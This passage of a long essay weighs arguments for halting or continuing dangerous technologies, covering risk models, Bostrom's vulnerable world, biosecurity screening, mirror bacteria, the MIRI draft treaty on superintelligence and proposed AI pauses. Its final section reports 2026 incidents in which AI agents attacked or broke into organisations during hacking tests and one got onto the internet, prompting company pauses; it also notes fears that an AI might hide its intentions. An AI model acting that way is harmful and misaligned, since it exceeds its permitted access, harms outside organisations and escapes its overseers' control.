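| Unlimited consumption at once and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies hardly any risk, because there is a limit to how much it can improve a life. Longer lives justify much more risk. Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life don't bring diminishing returns the way extra cars do.

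Jones finds that people who care more about future generations would accept less risk if AI brings only wealth. With *γ* at 2 and unlimited consumption, the highest risk they would accept falls from 7.1 per cent to 3.1. But if AI also halves the death rate, that limit rises to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. In a simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. The population then doubles, and someone who wants only to maximise total well-being would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction. Probably few people who worry about humanity's future would agree. Jones points out that his analysis treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that many people feel otherwise.

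Jones and the growth model largely agree about how people weigh risk, though their conclusions seem opposed. A high *γ* makes Jones's planner unwilling to risk developing AI, and it makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner spend heavily on safety. They differ about what happens if humanity doesn't develop AI. In Jones's model, a world without AI faces no existential risk, so refusing it means giving up only growth and longer lives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize earlier work for making exactly this assumption. If advanced AI would prevent engineered pandemics, for example, people should accept more risk from it than Jones's table suggests.

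Jones also leaves out the possibility of spending to make AI safer. He takes this up in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). A person who values their life at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying. In most of the cases he considers, this reasoning justifies spending at least 1 per cent of national income each year on reducing the danger from AI, even without counting future generations.

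### Whether a society can safely stand still

The physicist David Deutsch gives a less mathematical argument against stopping in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He divides societies into static ones, which suppress new ideas, and dynamic ones, which criticise old ideas and replace them. A static society can work well while its circumstances stay the same, but when something unexpected happens, its people keep doing what they have always done. *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* (2021) summarises his example of Easter Island, where people went on carving statues while their problems got worse.

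The account of Easter Island's collapse may be wrong. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, studied the DNA of 15 islanders and found no sign that the population had collapsed before Europeans arrived. Deutsch's general point doesn't depend on what happened there, however. People can't prepare a specific defence against a danger nobody has thought of, so their best protection is the ability to develop one quickly when the danger appears.

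Deutsch argues that a rule against anything untested weakens this ability. *the beginning of infinity optimism* (2017) quotes his complaint that a pessimistic civilisation overlooks the chance that the benefits of trying something new "might offset the risks". This is a good objection to a government that discourages invention in general, but a poor one to a ban on engineering deadlier viruses, since a society could forbid that and remain inventive in every other way.

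According to a reader's notes on *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch also holds that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow if they have the right knowledge. This gives some reason to expect that a defence against any particular weapon is possible. But the principle applies equally to weapons, and we can't infer from it whether the weapon or the defence will come first. Deutsch thinks that we survive by solving each problem as it comes up, but this works only if some people live long enough to solve it.

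In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that technological stagnation could be dangerous. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff who will eventually tire and fall if she stays where she is, so her best hope is to keep climbing to the top. If technology had stopped improving in the 1920s, people would have had to keep burning coal and oil until they ran short or badly damaged the climate. They needed further progress to develop solar panels and other clean energy sources.

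A society that stopped developing technology today would have to live indefinitely with nuclear weapons and some ability to alter viruses. If its yearly risk of existential catastrophe were 0.1 per cent, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the risk over fifty years would be about 5 per cent, and the society would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. MacAskill worries mainly about stagnation that sets in without anyone choosing it, as populations shrink and new ideas become harder to find, and that lasts for centuries.

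In terms of the cliff comparison, a supporter of relinquishment has to argue that there is a ledge, and that the climber would do better to rest on it than to climb toward loose rock. For Joy, the ledge would be a world that had given up its most dangerous research and continued the rest. MacAskill's argument would apply to that world only if it still faced dangers that only the forbidden research could remove.

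### Bostrom's urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known case that technological progress itself could destroy us. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided one mostly by luck, and we can't put a ball back.

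Bostrom illustrates this with what he calls "easy nukes". When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb, which turned out to need materials that are very hard to make. Bostrom asks us to imagine that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A single angry person could then have destroyed a city, and governments could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Such a bomb is physically impossible, but Szilard could not have known that in advance.

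Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

- **Easy nukes.** Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough to cause it.
- **Safe first strike.** Powerful countries gain a strong reason to attack, perhaps because whoever strikes first can destroy the other side's weapons.
- **Worse global warming.** Millions of people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the total is ruinous.
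- **Surprising strangelets.** An invention has a hidden danger that nobody notices until it is too late. (Strangelets are hypothetical particles that some people feared a physics experiment might create.)

Better defences, if anyone could build them in time, would help most against easy nukes. Clean energy could help with the warming, but a first strike is safe only because defences have failed. No defence is likely to help against a danger that nobody has noticed. Kurzweil's race between weapons and defences therefore covers only some of the ways technology could go wrong.

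Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and getting countries to cooperate, possibly with the help of global surveillance. He doesn't conclude that people should stop inventing. The death of 15 per cent of the world's population would meet his fairly low bar for devastation, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity always recovered. It therefore doesn't by itself show that progress is an existential risk.

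Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the urn as an example of danger that comes from technological advances. If each ball carries the same risk no matter when someone draws it, drawing more slowly only postpones the danger. Their main model suggests a further criticism, that inventions affect one another. The ability to engineer a virus is much less dangerous in a world that can quickly detect new diseases and make vaccines, so whether a ball is black depends partly on which balls came before it. Bostrom's own proposal to develop defences before weapons relies on this.

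In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim (2020) criticises the focus on single inventions. He thinks a complex society could become fragile without ever drawing a black ball, because its systems come to depend on one another in ways nobody fully understands. If he is right, neither banning the most dangerous technologies nor racing to build defences against them would address this important source of danger.

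Deutsch argues in his book that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. If he is right, we can't estimate how many black balls are left. That would undermine confident claims that the next century will be fatal, as well as confident claims that defences will keep up.

### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high today also expect it to fall later. Carl Sagan called the dangerous stage a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to avoid doing so. On this hypothesis, risk will stay high for a few centuries at most, then drop to a very low level and stay there.

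*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) shows how much the value of reducing risk depends on this hypothesis. In the model where every century carries the same risk, removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century. Thorstad then adds a time of perils with a risk of 20 per cent per century. If it lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.1 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries like our own. If it lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity will probably die out before it reaches safety.

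Kurzweil's side has to assume that the period of high risk is temporary, a "time of perils", because progress can raise the chance of long-term survival only if it eventually leads to safety. If risk stays high forever, progress still makes people richer and healthier, but it doesn't save them. Supporters of a pause have to make the same assumption if their reason is the vast future that humanity might have, since a pause that gets us safely past superintelligence achieves much less if something else is likely to kill us a century or two later. People who want permanent relinquishment expect the perils to end when we stop developing dangerous technology, so they need the technology that remains to be very safe.

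Someone who only wants to protect people alive now and their grandchildren can ignore these arguments. Joy's fear that a few people might wipe out the species doesn't depend on any view about the next ten thousand years.

Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. Pessimists usually attribute high risk to how powerful technology has become. Future technology will presumably be more powerful, which suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall has to explain why, and Thorstad examines three explanations.

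Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad complains that they say very little about how this would happen or how much it would help. Ord hopes, for example, that countries will become more united. A country with 5 per cent of the world's population might care about existential risk only for its own people's sake. If all countries acted as one, they would protect twenty times as many people, so existential risk would be at most twenty times as important to them, and the hypothesis needs a far larger change.

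Space settlement wouldn't be enough either. It would protect humanity from asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates that natural risk is tiny compared with man-made risk, and an engineered virus or a hostile AI might spread to the settlements.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best of the three explanations. He criticises an earlier version that Aschenbrenner published in 2020, in which risk came from how much people consumed, because most pessimists worry about dangerous technology instead. He also points out that safety research can create dangers of its own, as asteroid deflection might, and that countries tend to spend too little on protection when most of the benefit goes to foreigners.

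Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer the first of these points with their 2024 model, in which risk rises directly with technology. They believe the model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. But they assume that safety is affordable and that governments buy the right amount of it, which is close to assuming what Thorstad doubts. Their model shows how a time of perils could end and what would have to be true for that to happen.

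Thorstad deliberately leaves out Bostrom's suggestion that superintelligence might end the time of perils by managing all the other risks, saying the question is too difficult to settle in a single paper. The omission is important because many people on both sides of the AI debate expect superintelligence to do this. The most popular explanation of how the time of perils could end therefore depends on the technology that Yudkowsky and Soares most want to stop.

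### Offence and defence in engineered pathogens

We can't tell from any of these models whether defences are keeping up. Engineered pathogens are a good case to examine, because Ord considers them the largest man-made danger after AI and because the same research helps both attackers and defenders.

Someone who wants to build a virus may need to order DNA from a company that makes it, and many of these companies use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could get around this software. They used AI design tools to produce tens of thousands of versions of 72 dangerous proteins, including toxins. These versions had different sequences from the originals but would probably have the same shape. Some screening programs missed a large share of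 them. After their makers improved them, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

Kurzweil could fairly claim this as a success. Responsible researchers found the weakness before any known attacker used it, and they had a repair ready when they published. But even after the repair, the programs missed about 3 per cent of the most promising designs, and a determined attacker can keep trying. Screening also can't stop orders from companies that don't use it. The researchers worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful. Also, a toxin doesn't spread from person to person as a virus does.

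In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of these viruses, and 16 worked. A mixture of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one, so the method might lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics can't cure. The same approach might one day help somebody design a virus that infects people. The models' developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, a form of fine-grained relinquishment that did little to hinder the project.

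Vaccine development has become faster too. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, although the first vaccines of this type reached the public only eleven months later. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a target of 100 days. Even that might be too slow, because if infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, one case would become a billion in 90 days.

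Slowing the spread of a disease is easier than speeding up vaccine development. If masks and isolation made infections double every ten days instead of every three, an outbreak would take 300 days to grow from one case to a billion, instead of 90. Good masks, filtered air and ultraviolet lamps also work against new viruses, and an attacker would find it hard to design a virus that passes through a filter. But people need to have this equipment before an outbreak begins.

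Governments don't always buy such protection, even when they can afford it. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, we would expect the United States, one of the richest countries in history, to increase its spending on this kind of safety. Policy failures of this sort could refute the model, though a single decision doesn't, because the model describes the long run.

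A skilled attacker with a well-designed virus would probably have the advantage today, but this is a judgement, not a measurement, and it doesn't tell us how many people have both the skill and the wish to attack. Regular tests could provide better evidence. Investigators could send disguised orders to every DNA company each year and publish the share that got through. Health authorities could run drills with a harmless stand-in for a new virus, and time how long they took to detect it and to get masks and then vaccines to most of the population. If those times fell faster than new tools made attacks easier, that would be good evidence for Kurzweil's view, at least in biology, whereas unchanged times alongside improving tools would be good evidence for Joy's.

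We would learn much less from a long period without an engineered pandemic, because it could mean either that the defences work or that nobody capable of an attack has tried.

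## Whether restraint can be enforced and later lifted

Opponents of restraint often make three claims together: that it can't work because somebody will build the technology anyway, that it could work only under a tyranny, and that nobody would ever lift it once it was in place.

These claims differ in how much they matter. A lasting tyranny or a permanent ban would close off the future. If restraint simply fails, the dangerous technology arrives at about the time it would have anyway. That would waste a lot of effort and, if Kurzweil is right about underground research, might leave the world worse defended, but it wouldn't close off the future.

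### Restraint in biology since 1974

Supporters of restraint often cite the gene-splicing moratorium that ended at Asilomar in 1975. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

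Complying was fairly easy. Few laboratories could do the work, the field's leaders had asked for the restraint themselves, and the scientists who gave up the experiments were also the people most likely to be infected by them. They expected to start again soon, and they did. After the conference, the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made safety rules a condition of its grants, then relaxed them as experiments suggested the danger was smaller than feared. Even so, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene broke the rules in 1977 by using a piece of bacterial DNA that the institutes had not yet approved.

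The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which it had helped write, but kept developing them. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that worked on turning diseases such as plague into weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

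The convention had no inspectors, and Soviet leaders seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. But the United States had ended its own programme in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs, so complying meant giving up something it hardly wanted. This case supports Kurzweil's warning about secret work, although the people who carried on were well-funded scientists working for a superpower, not a terrorist cell, and they faced no inspections.

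Heritable genome editing, the germline engineering that McKibben wanted to prevent, has been done despite widespread bans. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in a 2020 survey that 75 of the 96 countries with a policy on it prohibited it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

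Only one scientist is known to have produced gene-edited babies. Most scientists disapprove, and most parents who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by screening embryos, so they lose little by obeying restrictions on editing. Compliance may weaken as editing gets safer, and by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing. One known offender is a good record only because he endangered a handful of children, and the same record would be a failure for contagious viruses, where a single offender could endanger far more people.

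### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria should be easy to give up by the standard of these cases. The molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA twists to the right. Chemists can already make reversed versions of some of these molecules, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of reversed molecules. According to RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026), immune systems, predators and most medicines work on molecules of the natural handedness, so a mirror bacterium might evade all of them, spread through the biosphere and do irreversible harm.

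Nobody has made a mirror organism. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should, and published a 299-page technical report with their reasons. Several of them had wanted to create mirror organisms themselves, but The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that their own analysis changed their minds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agree, and suggests this was possible because mirror bacteria seem to have few benefits to give up. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, gave countries a strategic advantage, and some people once hoped to use nuclear explosives for digging.

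This is a very narrow form of fine-grained relinquishment. Researchers could keep making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The United Nations University describes the risks from mirror molecules as low and those from self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

Two years after the warning, the restraint is still mostly voluntary. Scientists at a 2025 conference commemorating Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. A UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium. But The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert, Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed. It also notes that Britain's main research funder had only added mirror life to its guidance on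 research that people might misuse.

The United States Government (2026) went further on 20 July and prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms, as part of a wider policy on dangerous research. An institution that fails to report such work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But stopping privately funded work would take a new law, and the policy generally still lets people design dangerous organisms if they do so only on a computer. As of September, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), no government had banned mirror-life research by law, and scientists disagreed about whether governments should.

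The same policy shows how a narrow restraint can expand. It also stops federal funding for experiments that make ordinary germs more dangerous, and its wording is broad enough to worry even people who wanted tighter rules. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, fears that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly, according to Huxiu. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) cites other experts who said the limits could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

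Nobody could yet have broken the rule against making mirror bacteria, so their absence does not show that the warning worked. In 2024 the scientists who gave the warning thought that making one was at least a decade away. But laboratories are getting closer. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria, and BBC Science Focus reports that the UN's scientific advisers concluded in March that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts.

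Once someone is able to create mirror life, little may stop them except their own judgement. RAND's researchers point out in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary published by Homeland Security News Wire, that the materials are available worldwide. They think a scientist might go ahead after rejecting the warnings or deciding that the danger was controllable, and that a government might want mirror life as a weapon. They advise the United States to work openly with China, because an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

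### Counting the technologies that nobody built

Four famous cases are a poor basis for a general rule, but the legal scholar Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes how the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons that would have scattered "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Between 31 and 38 countries started or considered a nuclear weapons programme, and most gave it up.

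Maas thinks we underestimate how common restraint is. People remember the weapons that countries built and the treaties that failed, but a weapon that nobody built gets little attention and may have left no record. Historians may also assume that a government dropped a project only because it would never have worked.

A list of abandoned technologies also has an opposite bias, because it will include many bad ideas. Aircraft with nuclear engines were expensive as well as dangerous, so restraint isn't needed to explain why we don't have them. Maas accepts that the motives are often hard to untangle, and that real concern about risks, treaties, national reputation or public pressure seems to have stopped people in only a few cases. Some of his other cases are only delays, such as the flying shuttle, which weavers went without for five thousand years, apparently because nobody thought of it.

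AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue, to avoid counting ones that were abandoned because they were bad ideas. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied nuclear power, experiments in cooling the climate, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In each case people held back from something valuable. The group chose these cases because people had held back, so they can show that restraint is possible but not how often it happens. None of the three threatened human survival, and slower vaccine trials may well have led to more deaths.

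Restraint has worked for some technologies, but the record gives less reason to expect it to work for AI. Maas finds that people have given up technologies more easily when development was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. Most of these conditions hold for mirror bacteria. AI companies, however, sell each model while they build the next, and several of them are racing each other.

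### How much tyranny restraint needs

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether a totalitarian government could last forever. The worst of the twentieth century did not. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China changed after Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors took over, who could also see that freer countries were doing better.

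A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies and no better-off neighbours. Caplan thought new technology might solve its succession problem too, because a dictator who didn't age would never need a successor, and a cheap genetic test for personality could keep rebels out of the ruling party. He put the chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5 per cent. He would raise this estimate to 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries never fell.

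Caplan admits that these are guesses, but the last two differ by a factor of 250. He evidently thinks the risk depends mostly on whether separate countries survive. On that view, a treaty between independent governments would carry little of the danger, however strict its inspections, while a world state set up to enforce a ban would carry a great deal. Caplan worried that people might accept such a state out of fear of some other catastrophe.

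Ironically, his argument helps the supporters of restraint. Some of them want to give up technologies such as life extension and genetic screening, so a thorough ban might also deny a dictator these tools for staying in power. But the people who enforce a ban may exempt themselves from it.

In a 2019 paper on vulnerable worlds, Bostrom described what the most intrusive enforcement might look like. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software would monitor the recordings live, and if it detected anything suspicious, an official would watch and could send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculated that at about $140 per person per year, covering everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world income. He was illustrating what survival might require if anyone could cause mass destruction at home, and did not recommend the system for the world as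 it is.

Most restraint would need far less, because inspectors can usually watch something other than people.

| What people give up | What inspectors would have to watch |
|---|---|
| Large AI training runs | Buildings full of advanced chips, and the few factories that make them |
| Mirror bacteria | A few specialised laboratories now, and perhaps thousands of ordinary ones later |
| A whole field, such as nanotechnology | Much of the electronics, medical and instrument industries |
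| Advanced AI, once it is cheap to train | Home computers |
| All new technology | Nearly everybody |

So the claim that restraint requires tyranny is plausible for a permanent ban on all new technology but quite implausible for a ten-year limit on giant data centres. A technology can also move down the table as it gets cheaper, which makes it hard for anyone who wants to restrain AI to keep it near the top.

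### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed plan for doing this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and those using less would face no restrictions. Companies could keep their existing models, but the upper limit is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, so they could not train new ones on that scale.

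Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored building. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take roughly four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use to someone trying to evade the limits.

The 16 chips would not stay useless for long if research continued. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three years, they could train an equally capable model in about eight weeks. The agreement would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to check. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence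 agencies to find violators. The MIRI researchers think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, far fewer to watch than the eight billion who would wear Bostrom's tags.

Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could use stronger means to disrupt the countries' projects, with the obvious danger of starting a war over a data centre.

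Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that a government may do better by slowing down than by racing if its rivals slow down too, which could give it a reason to sign an agreement. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if a rival does, and 10 per cent if both of you slow down. If the rival is racing, you have a good reason to race as well. But if the rival is waiting, racing would raise your risk of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent, so you might well prefer to wait too.

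Carlsmith acknowledges that this works only if both governments believe in the danger. A government that thinks superintelligence is safe will race no matter what its rivals do. Recent diplomacy is not encouraging either. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules on weapons that choose their own targets, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks required consensus, so any country could block a proposal, and the 128 members agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028. But an army can gain from having such weapons when its enemy doesn't, whereas on Carlsmith's numbers nobody gains from racing alone.

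The MIRI researchers concede that governments could abuse a system that gathers AI chips into a few places and tracks researchers. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose argues that this is reason enough to reject a pause, since enforcing one would unacceptably raise the risk of "permanent global tyranny, itself an existential risk". The MIRI researchers answer that the present course is much worse, because whoever first controls an obedient superintelligence, perhaps only one to ten people, could dominate everyone else.

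Two of the same researchers, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, were less emphatic a few months earlier. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) rated the risk of a bad and lasting political order as medium under a coordinated halt, the same as if governments left AI to private companies much as they do now, and as high if the US government raced for dominance. Barnett and Scher preferred the halt mainly because they expected it to lower the risk of losing control of AI, and they doubted that governments would leave AI to companies for long.

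Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks it is silly to worry that an AI ban would lead to a world dictatorship. Treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, as with the agreements on global warming. Many ordinary people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but he expects them to turn against the ban as soon as it interferes with their laptops. If he is right, people would give up on it long before it became a tyranny, which would support the claim that restraint can't work.

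### Whether anyone would lift a ban

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett mentioned earlier) made the best-known case that a pause on AI might not end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 per cent, defining such a pause as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date.

Some moratoriums end quickly, as the one on gene splicing did, but others become permanent. Nuclear powers stopped testing bombs above ground in 1958, and a treaty made this permanent in 1963. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every reactor in the country.

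Whether a restriction is lifted seems to depend on who wants to resume the work and whether they can meet the conditions. Biologists were eager to resume gene splicing, and they could show that a weakened strain of bacteria was safe. Hardly anybody wanted to resume nuclear tests in the open air. AI resembles gene splicing in that powerful companies would be pressing to resume. But Barnett doubts that they could meet the conditions, because the main fear is that an AI will hide its intentions. If companies had to prove that it wasn't doing so, he thinks they might fail for decades or even centuries. Governments might also put off ending a pause because they expected the sudden jump that Bostrom feared would follow.

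Governments can also change their minds more than once, so neither a restraint nor its removal is necessarily permanent. In 2014, the United States paused funding for some research that makes viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and suspended a broader range of such work in 2025.

The restrictions in the MIRI draft would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, and the researchers suggest some signs of this:

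- a strong field of safety research with years of success behind it
- agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse
- a single, globally monitored project to build it carefully

They add that world leaders may want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the ban. Each extra condition would give someone another reason to oppose lifting it. If lifting the ban required the consent of both the United States and China, which would lead the coalition, either country could keep the ban in place worldwide.

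The researchers themselves worry more about the ban ending too soon. They can imagine leaders deciding that a secret project is about to succeed and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence first. Nuclear arms control has just had a milder setback of this kind. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, although the weapons were as dangerous as ever. UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) reports that the two countries' strategic arsenals have no binding limits for the first time since 1972. A treaty with an end date can lapse while people still need it, but one with conditions may outlast its purpose. Governments could reduce both dangers by voting every few years on whether to renew the ban, so its supporters would have to keep justifying it.

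Barnett goes further and claims that a pause could last more than a few decades only in a global police state. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban raised it by 1,000 per cent, a decade of progress would cancel the increase. Based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, he thinks people should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations. The MIRI draft sets its upper limit at the same figure, so a developer who stayed just below it might one day build what the agreement is meant to prevent. Governments would have to stop progress in both chips and algorithms. Since people improve algorithms through small experiments and published ideas, he thinks governments would have to police what we normally consider free speech.

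He compares the problem to tax havens, which survive because each one profits from refusing to cooperate, and the rewards of AI would be far greater. He also thinks the damage could outlast the ban. East Germans still vote differently from West Germans more than three decades after reunification, and a world that had lived under constant surveillance might not easily become free again.

If Barnett is right, a ban without a police state would eventually collapse. His estimate of 10 to 50 per cent therefore isn't an estimate of permanent stagnation. Most of the pauses it covers could last ten or thirty years and then fail or end, which would be a serious loss to people who died in the meantime but not an existential catastrophe. On this reasoning, the failure to lift a ban would be an existential catastrophe only if a tyranny kept the ban in force.

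Alexander is not sure that a long ban needs a police state. His example is California, which has made it extremely hard to build houses, something people a century ago would have thought impossible in a free country. But a house is large, stays where it is and can't be copied, so officials can block its construction with paperwork. The comparison fits data centres fairly well but fits algorithms badly, because they can be copied and moved easily.

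He has a different reason for wanting AI eventually. If humanity never gets it, he thinks there is a better than even chance that within a hundred years we will be dead, most likely from engineered diseases, or sliding into poverty and misrule. He puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a society can recover from poverty and misrule.

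Alexander's 50 per cent figure does not apply to a temporary ban either. By severely restricting everyone's computing power in a forecasting model, he could delay transformative AI from 2040 to 2070 at most. If the 50 per cent risk were spread evenly over the century, those thirty years would carry a risk of about 19 per cent, close to his figure for AI. But he expects most of these troubles to take a few generations to become critical, so the risk over the first thirty years should be lower. He concludes that short and carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much danger of social collapse.

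### The pauses of 2026

AI companies halted parts of their own work several times in 2026. In July, during a test of the agents' hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later, it started releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests. In August, the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

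OpenAI's September pause, after an agent got onto the internet, was broader and covered nearly all work in which its most capable models use tools. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a longer slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hoping to gain "an extra year or two". He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate around the world. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. On 30 November, Amodei announced that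 Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by six weeks, until at least the middle of January 2027.

A delay of an extra year or two could not freeze humanity's development, and inspectors could probably enforce it by monitoring data centres. But no country could safely delay that long alone. The MIRI researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused by itself, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei's proposal would therefore need China's cooperation, which makes it a much bigger step than anything the companies have done so far.

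The company halts show that a laboratory can stop for a few weeks in the middle of a race and then resume. They are weak evidence about a global ban because they were easy. Each company was repairing a fault in its own systems, which it had good reasons to do anyway. Its rivals didn't have to stop, and nobody had to search for hidden laboratories. A long ban would be hard to enforce because chips and algorithms would become much cheaper, and the halts were too short for that to happen.

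They are no better as evidence that people would lift a ban, because the companies wanted to resume and needed nobody's permission. Under a treaty, governments would decide. Officials would be blamed if they allowed superintelligence and it caused a disaster, but rarely if they refused and cures went undiscovered.

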